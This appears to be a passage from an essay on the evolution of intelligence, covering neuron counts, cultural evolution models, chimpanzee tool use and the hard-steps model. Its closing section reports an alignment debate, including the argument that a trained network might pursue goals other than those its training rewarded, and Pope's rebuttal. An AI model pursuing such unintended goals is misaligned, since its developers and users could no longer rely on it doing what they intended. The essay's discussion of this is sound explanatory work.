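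Brain size alone is a poor guide to these abilities. The encephalization quotient is an animal's brain mass divided by the mass expected for its body size. Some dolphins score above 4 and humans about 7, but the African elephant scores only 1.3, and capuchin monkeys score higher than great apes. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) instead counted neurons, using the method later used on ravens and macaws. One African elephant had 257 billion neurons, three times the human total. But 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, perhaps because an elephant controls a muscular trunk and processes calls too low for people to hear. Its cortex weighed twice as much as a human's but held about a third as many neurons.

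Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, found a similar pattern in a whale, and used a formula for whales and hoofed mammals to predict the numbers for other species:

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the cortex | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killer whale | 6.1 kg | 4.7 billion | Predicted |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 5.6 billion | Counted in one animal |
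| Short-finned pilot whale | 2.8 kg | 3.0 billion | Predicted |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 3.2 billion | Counted in one animal |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 16 billion | Counted |
| Chimpanzee | 0.45 kg | 6 to 7 billion | Counted |

The table contains no actual count for any dolphin, a group that includes killer whales and pilot whales. The same formula gives roughly 2 billion for a bottlenose dolphin, about as many as a macaw has.

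An older method, which counts neurons under a microscope in small samples of cortex and scales up, gives a very different answer. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) used it on ten long-finned pilot whales and estimated 37.2 billion neurons, almost twice the human figure from the same kind of sampling. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute this high count to undersampling. An earlier study of minke whales had counted at most 215 neurons per brain and estimated 12.8 billion in the cortex, four times what Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found.

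That explanation seems incomplete. Too small a sample should make some estimates too low and others too high, yet all ten pilot whale estimates were between 29 and 46 billion. The new count also has weaknesses. It comes from half the brain of one minke whale, and minke whales separated from the dolphin lineage some 30 million years ago. The low figures fit much better with counts from other mammals, but someone needs to apply the newer method to a dolphin.

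Whales may also have evolved large brains for a reason unrelated to intelligence. One hypothesis is that their brains grew partly to keep themselves warm, because water draws heat from a body about 90 times faster than air does. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that all the cortical neurons in minke whales contain a protein linked to heat production, compared with about 35 per cent in related land mammals. Other researchers think social life drove the growth.

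Dolphins lack hands and can't light fires underwater, so they couldn't develop pottery or metalworking however intelligent they became. Elephants live on land and can handle objects with their trunks, but they may not benefit enough from tools. An adult elephant eats grass, leaves and bark that it can reach without tools, and it has few predators. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has measured how much a better tool would help an elephant. Chimpanzees have hands and more cortical neurons than elephants, and tools help them get hidden food, but they haven't developed technology like ours either.

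### What a large brain costs

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Children spend many years growing and training that brain before they can support themselves, which increases the chance that they die before having offspring.

Elephants seem to have faced a similar problem. According to *Aging*, a paper on elephant biology, elephants and humans have separately accumulated unusually many changes in proteins that help cells produce energy. A dwarf elephant that lived in Sicily around half a million years ago had a brain about four times as large as expected for its body size, and it appears to have matured late, as humans do.

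The demands of supporting a large brain can explain why large brains are uncommon, but they can't alone explain why only humans developed technology, since elephants and whales support heavier brains than ours. These demands explain more when weighed against the benefits of a large brain. According to the cultural explanation that Burkart and colleagues favour, those benefits are greatest when the young can learn from others.

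### Why cumulative culture is hard to start

Many animals learn from one another, but few seem to build up knowledge over generations. In *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (1996), Boyd and Richerson asked why so few do, given how useful such knowledge has been to humans.

Boyd and Richerson distinguish two ways of learning from others. A young monkey that follows its mother ends up where the good food is, and then learns by itself what to eat. Because each monkey has to learn for itself, any better technique that one finds is lost when it dies. An animal that can learn a new action by watching can start from the improved version. Boyd and Richerson think that cumulative culture needs this second ability, and that it is hard to evolve because it brings little benefit while it is rare.

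Suppose a skill brings a benefit D, and an animal has a chance δ of learning it alone. In each generation there is a chance γ that the environment changes and makes the old skill useless. The mental equipment for imitation has a cost K. In the simplest case, each imitator watches one member of the previous generation, and imitating takes as much effort as learning alone. A rare imitator then gains only if the animal it watches has the skill (chance δ), the skill still works (1 − γ), and the imitator would not have learned it anyway (1 − δ). Imitation therefore spreads from rarity only if

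δ(1 − γ)(1 − δ)D > K.

Once everyone imitates, the skill becomes common and there is usually someone worth watching. Imitation then persists if

δ(1 − γ)(1 − δ)D / (γ + (1 − γ)δ) > K.

The barrier to starting imitation is highest for hard skills, where imitation would be most valuable. For a hard skill, with δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, imitation can persist at any cost up to about 0.79D, but it can only get started if it costs less than about 0.047D. For an easy skill, with δ = 0.5, the two limits are 0.49D and 0.25D.

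In a second model, animals can improve a behaviour little by little. A rare imitator benefits from only one generation's learning, but when imitation is common, each imitator benefits from the learning of many generations. Boyd and Richerson call this gap an "adaptive valley", and suggest that a lineage crosses it only if the ability to imitate first evolves for another purpose. For example, an animal that understood others' goals in order to predict their behaviour could later use that understanding to copy them.

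Capuchin monkeys support their view that cleverness isn't enough. Capuchins use tools and live in groups, but they did not learn by imitation in the laboratory experiments available in 1996. More recently, however, bumblebees learned the two-step puzzle from trained bees, which suggests that learning a hard skill from others is less rare than they assumed.

The obstacle may come later, when an animal has to improve on what it copied. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* describes a tournament between learning strategies. Strategies that refined existing behaviour generally did badly where little refinement had happened before, although the best entries did well by refining selectively. Refinement, like copying, is therefore hard to start when it is rare.

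### Language

Language could help by letting people explain a technique instead of only showing it. In laboratory experiments, each person in a chain has learned from the one before how to make paper aeroplanes, hand-axes or baskets. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, improvements accumulate more readily when people can teach or talk, and in larger or partly connected groups. But people can improve a design without understanding why it works, as long as they copy the successful versions.

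All the participants in these experiments grew up with language and teaching, so the results can't show that culture first took off because of language. Stone toolmaking is more than two million years old, and nobody knows whether its makers could talk. Language would also have been hard to start, because a speaker gains little when nobody else understands. Boyd and Richerson mention earlier models in which communication evolves only if senders and receivers both change.

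Even so, language is probably the best candidate for what sped up culture once it had begun. It can describe things out of sight and plans that nobody has tried yet, which a demonstration usually can't.

### Whether the first species shut out the rest

Another explanation is pre-emption, the idea that the first technological species keeps others from filling the same niche. Boyd and Richerson point out that humans became the most widespread mammal on Earth as hunter-gatherers. Farming and industry have since left other large animals with even less room. Neanderthals disappeared around 40,000 years ago, after modern humans spread into Europe, which is consistent with pre-emption, though a changing climate and small populations may have contributed.

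The first species to evolve technological intelligence would find itself alone even if such intelligence tended to evolve every few million years. Hominins separated from the chimpanzee lineage less than 10 million years ago, and people went from the first farms to spacecraft in about 12,000 years. Because that last step was so quick, two lineages would have to reach it at almost the same time to meet as equals. This makes it harder to use our single case to estimate how likely such intelligence is to evolve.

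But pre-emption can't explain why no species reached human-level intelligence before us. One reason may be that there were few candidates. Even troodontids, small birdlike dinosaurs with unusually large brains for their group, had brains only about as large for their bodies as those of ostriches and chickens. Most of today's cleverest mammals and birds belong to lineages whose brains became large within roughly the last 40 million years.

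The dolphin family and its closest relatives went through their last major increase in relative brain size 15 to 20 million years ago, which gave them more time than hominins needed to evolve human-level intelligence. For almost all of that period, no technological species existed to get in their way, so something else must have held them back.

### How far chimpanzees get

Chimpanzees in the Congo region push a strong stick through hard soil to reach an underground termite nest. Then they pull a plant stem through their teeth to give it a brush-like tip, thread it down the tunnel and fish out termites. Because sticks and stems rot, it is hard to know whether one chimpanzee could have invented all this or whether later generations added to a simpler method.

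Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues (2024), in *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*, compared genetic signs of past migration with chimpanzee feeding behaviours at 35 sites across Africa. Young female chimpanzees usually move to a new group when they mature, and can take techniques with them. According to the University of Zurich's account, *"Genetic Time Machine" Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures*, the team sorted the behaviours by whether they need no tools, a simple tool or a set of tools. Toolsets showed the strongest links between populations that are now far apart, as one would expect if chimpanzees rarely invent them and mostly learn them from others. Where one site had a toolset and another had a simpler version, migration had connected the two in the past.

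This is the best evidence so far that chimpanzee culture accumulates, but the history is still an inference. Sceptics reply that any chimpanzee might invent these techniques if it had the right materials and a reason to use them. *Untrained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) Fail to Imitate Novel Actions* proposes testing this by giving the materials to animals that have never seen the technique and checking whether any of them invents it.

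Kathelijne Koops and colleagues gave stones and nuts to a group of wild chimpanzees that didn't crack nuts. The group did not start, although a nearby community cracks nuts regularly (Scimex's *Chimpanzees need teachers to learn tool-use*). In another experiment, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues studied two groups totalling 66 chimpanzees. They trained one animal in each group to operate a puzzle box that the others had failed to work out, and 14 untrained animals then learned to operate it.

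Chimpanzees can learn skills from others that they don't invent themselves, and some of their skills probably depend on this, but large differences from humans remain. In Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate*, Van Leeuwen says that people readily copy actions with no obvious purpose, while chimpanzees mostly don't, and suspects that the main causes of the cultural gap lie elsewhere. Captive adults also failed a test of social learning reported in *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*. Hominins were making such tools more than two million years ago.

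In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman therefore propose a different dividing line: animal cultures eventually reach a limit and ours doesn't. They accept that other species accumulate culture. Humpback whale songs, for instance, become more complex as they spread. Morgan suggests in Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) that other animals may struggle to imagine long sequences of actions, or goals nested inside other goals. Even making porridge involves fetching a pot, measuring ingredients, and cooking and serving them, and each stage has its own steps that must come in the right order.

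### A threshold or a combination

Humans may have more of the same general ability as other clever animals, with a modest increase taking them past a threshold. Alternatively, humans may have combined several abilities that other animals have separately.

A small invented model shows how a threshold could work. Suppose a population knows n techniques. In each generation it invents i new ones from scratch and forgets a fraction l of the old ones. Each existing technique also leads, on average, to r further techniques. Then

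next n = n + i + rn − ln.

Suppose that each generation a population invents i techniques from scratch, loses a fraction l of those it already has, and adds a fraction r by building on them. If r is smaller than l, the number of techniques levels off at i / (l − r). With i = 5 and l = 0.10, a population that never builds on what it knows (r = 0) levels off at 50 techniques, and one with r = 0.08 levels off at 250. At r = 0.12 the number grows without limit, eventually by about 2 per cent a generation, which doubles it every 35 generations. A small change in how well individuals build on existing knowledge can therefore determine whether a culture stalls or keeps growing. *The Number of Cultural Traits Is Correlated with Female Group Size* draws a similar contrast between humans, whose innovation rate rises with the number of traits they already have, and chimpanzees, whose culture shows no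 exponential growth.

The human brain provides some support for the threshold reading. Our cortex has about as many neurons as expected for a primate cortex of its mass, so the neuron count shows no sign of a radically new design. If this reading is right, the step from animal-level to human-level intelligence is fairly easy wherever the benefits of a larger brain outweigh the drawbacks. A lineage might improve for millions of years with little visible effect, and then change quickly.

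On the combination reading, human-level intelligence requires several components that are scattered across many lineages. Many songbirds learn their songs by imitation but copy little else. Crows and capuchins use tools, dolphins live in complex societies, and elephants have long lives and good memories. On this view, a cleverer dolphin would still not develop technology, because it would have no hands. How easily a lineage could reach human-level intelligence would depend on which components it lacked. If each of five necessary components occurred independently in a fifth of clever lineages, only one lineage in 3,125 would have all five. The true odds would probably be better, since innovation, tool use and social learning tend to occur together in birds and primates.

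The human record fits a mixture of the two. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich observe in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals without cultural learning. Brains reached their modern size long before farming or writing, so the recent rapid growth of technology can't have come from a sudden jump in individual intelligence. The threshold seems to have been cultural, and crossing it probably required several things, including hands, accurate copying and, at some point, language. If so, animal-level intelligence is necessary for human-level intelligence but often doesn't lead to it.

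Contact between groups may have been another component. Gunasekaram and colleagues propose that chimpanzee culture stayed simple because chimpanzee groups had limited contact, and that early humans moved between groups more. If they are right, better-connected chimpanzees should keep adding to their techniques. If Morgan is right that chimpanzees are limited by how they plan, more contact should spread existing techniques further, but their culture should then level off again.

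## Estimating the odds from a single planet

Earth is the only planet known to have life, and a technological species evolved on it. Because of an observation selection effect, this may tell us very little about how easily such species evolve. Any species able to ask about the odds of its own evolution will find that its ancestors succeeded, even if the same thing happens on only one living planet in a trillion.

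Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examined how much evidence remains after allowing for the effect. They were responding to the argument that engineers should be able to build a human-level mind because evolution produced one without foresight. That argument assumes that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom contrast a universe where human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life with one where it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. In either universe, every civilisation would find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet.

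This bias doesn't affect traits that evolved outside the human line of descent. We could have evolved on a planet without bats or dolphins, so we were not guaranteed to find echolocation on ours. Suppose echolocation exists on either 1 per cent or 100 per cent of planets with observers, and the two seem equally likely at first. Finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. Intelligence in crows, elephants and octopuses is evidence of the same kind, because the selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolving a brain like a crow's or an octopus's from a simple nervous system is probably not exceedingly hard.

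### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

How much our own existence counts as evidence depends on an unsettled question about probability. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, then creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes up in a separate numbered room and knows how the experiment works.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If you then learn you are in room 7, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone has a room number of ten or lower if the coin landed heads, but only 1 per cent of people do if it landed tails.

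Under the self-indication assumption, you should also favour hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. You therefore start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Seeing the number 7 cancels that advantage and leaves heads and tails equally likely.

The rules lead to very different conclusions about intelligence. If the reference class is evolved civilisations, self-sampling implies that our existence tells us nothing about how easily intelligence evolves, since every civilisation comes from a planet where it did. Under self-indication, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily. A universe where most planets with life produce civilisations has about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many civilisations as Shulman and Bostrom's unlucky universe, so self-indication raises its odds relative to the unlucky universe by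 that factor. Other evidence could favour the unlucky universe by a trillion trillion to one without making any practical difference to the conclusion.

Self-indication favours universes in which many species reach our stage but few go on to fill their galaxies. It does not favour universes in which intelligence evolves as easily as possible, because we appeared late in Earth's history and see no sign of anyone else. Observers in that position would be rare if intelligence arose quickly everywhere and then spread.

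Self-indication is hard to accept because it settles an empirical question almost before anyone looks at the evidence. It also implies that anyone who gives even a small chance to an infinite population of observers like us must become certain that it exists. The problem with self-sampling is that its answers depend on the reference class. If the class in the coin example includes only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, learning the room number doesn't change the odds for the coin. The calculations below use self-sampling with civilisations as the reference class, because under self-indication crows and octopuses would hardly affect the answer.

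Daniel Whitmire rejects the idea that our existence is uninformative. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) discusses the origin of life. The usual argument gives life on Earth a probability of 1, whether or not life starts easily, because we are already here. Whitmire objects that we should assess known evidence by asking how likely it was before it happened. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) uses this objection to set a lower limit on a standard estimate of how many civilisations exist.

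The objection works well for a planet picked in advance, where finding life would be good evidence that life starts easily. But nobody picked Earth in advance, and in a large enough universe life would almost certainly appear somewhere even if it started very rarely. This returns to the original disagreement over whether to treat Earth as a random planet or as a random planet with observers.

### What repeats are worth

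An invented example shows how much evidence repeats could provide. Suppose ten lineages besides our own had an opportunity to evolve some form of intelligence, each with the same independent chance p. The probability that exactly k of them did so is

C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k lineages from ten. Two values of p give these results:

| Observation | Probability if p = 0.3 | Probability if p = 0.001 | Odds |
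|---|---|---|---|
| Three repeats | 27% | 1 in 8 million | About 2 million to one for p = 0.3 |
| No repeats | 2.8% | 99% | About 35 to one for p = 0.001 |

Both rows could describe Earth, with the first representing flexible problem-solving and the second representing human-level technology.

The ten lineages exclude the human one because of the selection effect. Including its success would multiply the odds for p = 0.3 over p = 0.001 by another 300, and the self-indication assumption would justify doing so.

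The two-million figure also assumes that the lineages were independent. If the three successful ones owed their intelligence to a single change in an ancestor that only they shared, they would count as one success among eight lineages, and the odds would fall to about 25 to one. An ancestor that humans also share is a bigger problem, because we can't tell from how often its descendants evolved intelligence whether it had some very rare feature that intelligence requires.

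Shared ancestry weakens the evidence from failures as well. If ten lineages all failed because of one inherited limitation, they count as little more evidence than a single failure, which favours p = 0.001 by only 1.4 to one. Pre-emption has a similar effect, since the first technological species may stop others from following. If only two of the ten lineages had a real opportunity before humans took over, the odds are about two to one instead of 35 to one. Pre-emption doesn't weaken the evidence from the three repeats, because those lineages succeeded despite any competition.

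The 35 to one ratio also depends on comparing with p = 0.3. Having no repeats favours p = 0.001 over p = 0.05 by less than two to one, and it barely distinguishes p = 0.001 from a p of one in a trillion. The lack of a second technological species is therefore decent evidence that such species do not evolve readily, but very weak evidence that they are almost impossible.

In his slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman judges that the real evolutionary record doesn't give extreme odds under self-sampling, so the answer still depends on prior beliefs. He leaves three main possibilities open. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, there may be a hard step between animals like crows and humans, or early nervous systems may have happened to have a design that evolution could keep extending. In the third case, every clever animal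 benefited from the same luck.

### Luck that clever animals may share

Crows, octopuses and humans evolved on the same planet, so comparing them can't show whether intelligence depended on luck in the laws of physics, the layout of the Solar System or Earth's geology. They may also have shared more recent luck. An asteroid impact 66 million years ago wiped out the large dinosaurs, and the largest-brained birds and mammals evolved afterwards. If intelligence needed a disaster of about that size, then crows, elephants and humans all depended on the same accident. Cephalopods are a somewhat better comparison, though the extinction also removed many of their competitors and predators.

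Shulman and Bostrom also considered the possibility that the common ancestor had, by luck, some obscure mechanism that later made large brains possible, much as PAX6 was already available to lineages that evolved eyes. An obvious candidate is the nervous system itself, which they described as having evolved only once. Every clever animal inherited neurons, so if neurons were a fluke, comparing these animals would not reveal it.

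Nervous systems may have evolved more than once. Comb jellies (ctenophores) are gelatinous sea animals that swim with rows of beating hairs and have a net of nerve cells. According to *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore adds insights*, there is growing evidence that they were among the first lineages to split from all other living animals. Sponges and placozoans (tiny, flat marine animals) have no neurons. If comb jellies split off first, either the ancestors of sponges and placozoans had neurons and lost them, or nervous systems evolved at least twice.

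The comb jelly nervous system is unusual enough to make a separate origin plausible. *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* reports that comb jellies have cell connections with a distinctive three-part structure and many signalling molecules found in no other animals, and that they lack small transmitter molecules that other animals use. Some neurons in young comb jellies also fuse into a continuous net, while neurons in most animals are separate cells. The fusion is weaker evidence than the chemistry, since it may be a later specialisation and some other animals also have fused neurons. *Alternative neural systems* argues for separate origins whichever of two competing family trees for early animals is correct.

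These differences aren't conclusive, because lineages that separated more than 550 million years ago could both have replaced much of an inherited system. Even two separate origins might be parallel evolution, since the ancestor of all animals may already have had many of the proteins that nerve cells use.

A second origin of neurons, in comb jellies, would still make neurons look less like a fluke, because we could have evolved whether or not comb jellies had them. But it would not show that a nervous system capable of supporting a large brain is easy to evolve. Comb jellies never evolved a large brain, and vertebrates, insects and octopuses all inherited their neurons from the other origin. If only one of the two designs could support a large brain, our ancestors must have had that one, because otherwise we would not be here to observe it.

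Animal intelligence may also be hard to extend. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to chess programs, which beat people by methods that programmers can't easily adapt to other tasks. If a crow's brain has similar limits, how easily it evolved is not evidence about how easily human-level intelligence evolves. The primate brain clearly could be extended, but the selection effect guarantees this for our own lineage.

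### How timing limits the number of hard steps

The dates of major events provide evidence about stages that didn't repeat. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's stable lifetime of about 10 billion years. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually took about as long, the match would be a coincidence, because Carter saw no reason for biology and the physics of stars to work on similar timescales. If it usually took far longer, only lucky planets would have observers, and those observers would tend to arrive late. Carter thought the last explanation was the most likely.

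His explanation requires at least one hard step, a step with an expected waiting time longer than the planet stays habitable. Suppose n hard steps must happen in order, with small constant chances per year of r₁, r₂ and so on. The probability that all of them happen by time x is approximately

r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ × xⁿ / n!

Here xⁿ covers all the combinations of times at which the steps could fall, and dividing by n! keeps only the combinations in the right order. For the probability that the steps all happen before the planet becomes uninhabitable at time T, replace x with T. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the share of successful planets that finish by x:

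P(finished by x, given success by T) = (x/T)ⁿ.

The chances per year cancel out, so the date of the last step is evidence about how many hard steps there were, but not about whether a hard step would normally take ten billion years or ten trillion.

In *New Hard Steps Results*, the economist Robin Hanson recounts noticing in 1998 that the gaps between hard steps don't reveal how difficult each step is either. He imagined people with one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, where we hear only about those who succeed. The three hardest locks take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, but in successful attempts each takes about a quarter of an hour, and a lock that normally took a million years would take about the same time.

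Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and one estimate gives it another 1.1 billion years before the brightening Sun makes it uninhabitable. Humans therefore appeared after about 80 per cent of the available time. Hanson calculated that if there were seven hard steps, 21 per cent of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did, because 0.8⁷ = 0.21. Other numbers of steps give:

| Hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
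|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 14 | 4% |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion |

The date fits well with a handful of hard steps but not at all with hundreds. Extraordinary luck may have got our ancestors past a few obstacles, but it can't have sped up every stage of evolution. Carter first proposed only one or two hard steps. Later researchers proposed more because estimates of how long Earth will stay habitable had shortened, and Carter reconsidered the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

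The model also makes it unlikely that recent human evolution included more than one hard step. If there were seven hard steps and the last was the origin of humans, the chance that another fell within the roughly 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees is under 1 per cent. The combination of hands, accurate copying and language may still have required several easier steps.

If intelligence requires n hard steps, doubling the time a planet stays habitable multiplies its chance of evolving intelligence by 2ⁿ, or 128 for seven steps. Shulman and Bostrom note that stars lighter than the Sun are more common and last longer. If their planets are suitable for life, a large number of hard steps implies that most civilisations should live around them, which makes it surprising that we orbit the Sun.

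The early start of life on Earth is only weak evidence that life starts easily. Life appeared within a few hundred million years of the end of heavy meteorite bombardment, but if later steps in evolution are slow, observers can evolve only where life began early enough to leave time for those steps. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) describes an analysis by Spiegel and Turner whose result depended mostly on its starting assumptions. Earth's history was compatible with life being either nearly certain to start or astronomically unlikely to.

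### Whether the environment caused the delay

Carter's argument assumes that nothing else delayed human evolution. Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that humans appeared late because Earth took billions of years to become suitable for them (*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, 2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2025).

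The five most popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells (the complex cells of animals, plants and fungi), many-celled animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems improbable mainly because it appears to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations for such apparently unique events.

An evolutionary event can look unique because extinction erased the other cases. Plants and algae can photosynthesise because an ancestral cell took in a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists widely treated this as a unique event. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired a different photosynthetic bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago, and biologists know of just three photosynthetic species in the group. If those species had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know that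 the event had happened twice.

The other explanation is a broader form of pre-emption, in which the first success may also change the environment so that nothing similar can start. Photosynthesis, for instance, filled the air with oxygen and ended the oxygen-free conditions in which life began.

Oxygen is also the best-documented reason for a delay. Mills and colleagues compare how much each stage needs with the history of the atmosphere:

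| Stage | Oxygen needed, compared with today | When the air reliably had enough |
|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotic cells | 0.001 to 0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Many-celled animals | Perhaps 0.1 to 1% | Disputed |
| Humans | 53 to 59% | 420 to 400 million years ago |
| Open fires | 88% | About the same time |

People could therefore have lived on Earth only during the last 9 per cent or so of its history.

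This is a good explanation of why no technological species existed two billion years ago. It doesn't show that such a species was likely once there was enough oxygen, or explain why one took another 400 million years to appear. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable environment can explain when something evolved without explaining how, and they don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model.

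Their account does change what we can infer about the most recent stages. Suppose we start counting when the air first had enough oxygen for humans, and about 1.1 billion years remain. Humans then appeared 0.4 billion years into a 1.5-billion-year period, or 27 per cent of the way through. With one hard step in that period, 27 per cent of successful planets would finish this early, and with two, only 7 per cent would. The date at which humans appeared therefore gives no reason to think there were several hard steps between the first land animals and us, though it is compatible with one.

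### Replies and tests

In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a reply to Mills and colleagues, Hanson accepts that any particular step might have had to wait for the environment, but thinks they leave two facts unexplained. The first is that the major steps are spaced at roughly equal intervals, each about as long as the time Earth has left. The second is that the universe looks empty, although civilisations should be common if nothing on the way to humans was improbable. On Mills and colleagues' account, something would have to stop almost every civilisation from expanding visibly across space.

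The equal spacing is weaker evidence than it seems. The hard-steps model predicts equal spacing only on average, and the gaps in any one history should vary widely. If five steps are timed at random, the longest of the four gaps between them is at most three times the shortest in only about one history in ten. The gaps that Mills and colleagues report differ by a factor of two to three, so they are more regular than the model predicts. This may be partly because researchers have used even spacing as a criterion for choosing candidate steps.

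The apparent absence of alien civilisations is a better objection. Mills and colleagues point out that most people who search for alien signals aren't puzzled by finding none, because they have searched so little of the sky. This could explain why nobody has detected a civilisation like ours, but it is less convincing for the civilisations that concern Hanson, which would transform whole galaxies and be visible from far away.

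Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two views by adding delays to the hard-steps model. Photosynthesis evolved perhaps half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air, and it took eukaryotes a billion years or more to change the planet enough for large animals. If the delays add up to D, the average time of the last step is

(nT + D) / (n + 1).

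Watson takes T as 5.7 billion years and places humans 80 per cent of the way through. The best fit is four hard steps without delays, or between two and three with delays of 1.5 billion years. Watson suggests that the hard steps were photosynthesis, probably eukaryotic cells, and the combination of traits that separates humans from other animals.

The case for counting the evolution of a technological species as a hard step is weak. Watson considers it unlikely because such a species could apparently have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. But we might also see a wait of 500 million years if such a species took 300 million years to evolve on average, which is far too short for a hard step.

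*Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which oxygen takes longer to build up the earlier photosynthesis evolves, because phosphorus is limited. If that is right, the date when oxygen rose depended partly on the planet's chemistry, not only on when a lucky mutation happened. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall) extends Carter's model to include catastrophes that undo a step, which could also make intelligence evolve late.

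Telescopes may provide a better test than Earth's history. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, almost no other planet should have an oxygen-rich atmosphere. If there were no hard steps, most Earth-like planets that have had life for long enough should have one. Oxygen alone wouldn't be conclusive, because some processes produce it without life. Watson recommends looking for methane as well, since the two gases react with each other and something must keep replacing them. The Galileo spacecraft detected this combination when it observed Earth.

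Life on an oxygen-rich planet would be a repeat outside the human line, like octopuses, but its history would be much more independent of ours. Finding it would be strong evidence that photosynthesis is not a hard step, but it would not show whether brains and technology usually follow. Mills and colleagues predict that, if there were no hard steps, signs of technology should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Failing to find any would be harder to interpret, because technological species might evolve often but not last long.

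## Whether trained networks count as another independent origin

Nobody has found life on another planet to compare with life on Earth, but artificial neural networks offer another comparison. Training a network is a search, like the evolution that produced crows, but it adjusts numbers in a computer and doesn't involve cells, bodies or offspring. If training also produces general intelligence, that supports the idea that general intelligence is an attractor, though how strongly depends on how much of the networks' ability comes from humans.

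### Evolution and training step by step

Evolution works on a population whose members differ in their genes. Mutation and sexual reproduction create new differences, useful or not. Genes become more common when the animals carrying them leave more surviving offspring. The number of offspring is a crude signal because it reflects everything about an animal, from its immune system to its memory.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which usually start out random. The network reads a passage and gives a probability to each word that might come next. Its error, called the loss, is

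loss = −log(probability given to the actual next word).

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would have reduced the loss, and moves the weight that way. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. The model attempts tasks, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored highly more likely.

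Learning within an animal's lifetime resembles each process in some ways:

| | Evolution | Learning in one lifetime | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes across a population | Connections in one brain | Weights in one network |
| What changes it | Differences in reproduction | Experience | Gradient descent |
| Signal | Surviving offspring | Prediction errors and rewards | Prediction errors, then scores on tasks |
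| What passes on | Genes | Whatever others learn by watching or being taught | Exact copies of the weights, plus code, data and methods |

Developers can copy a finished network with everything it has learned, which no animal can do for its young.

### Which process training resembles

People who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what humans intend, often use evolution to predict how trained systems will behave in new situations. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet people use contraception. A network might likewise pursue something other than what its training rewarded. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critical essay, points out that evolution has no goals and restates the argument without them. In the restated version, evolution corresponds to a loss function, humans don't try to minimise that loss, and so AI systems won't try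 to minimise theirs.

Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the comparison picks the wrong process, because each person's brain learns afresh from its own surroundings rather than being trained by evolution in one environment and then released into another. Ancient and modern people are therefore more like two networks trained on different data, and the difference in their behaviour is poor evidence about how one trained network will behave when its inputs change. This is a good point about learned behaviour, but it applies less well to inherited drives, because genes that evolved in the ancestral environment still influence what a modern brain finds rewarding.

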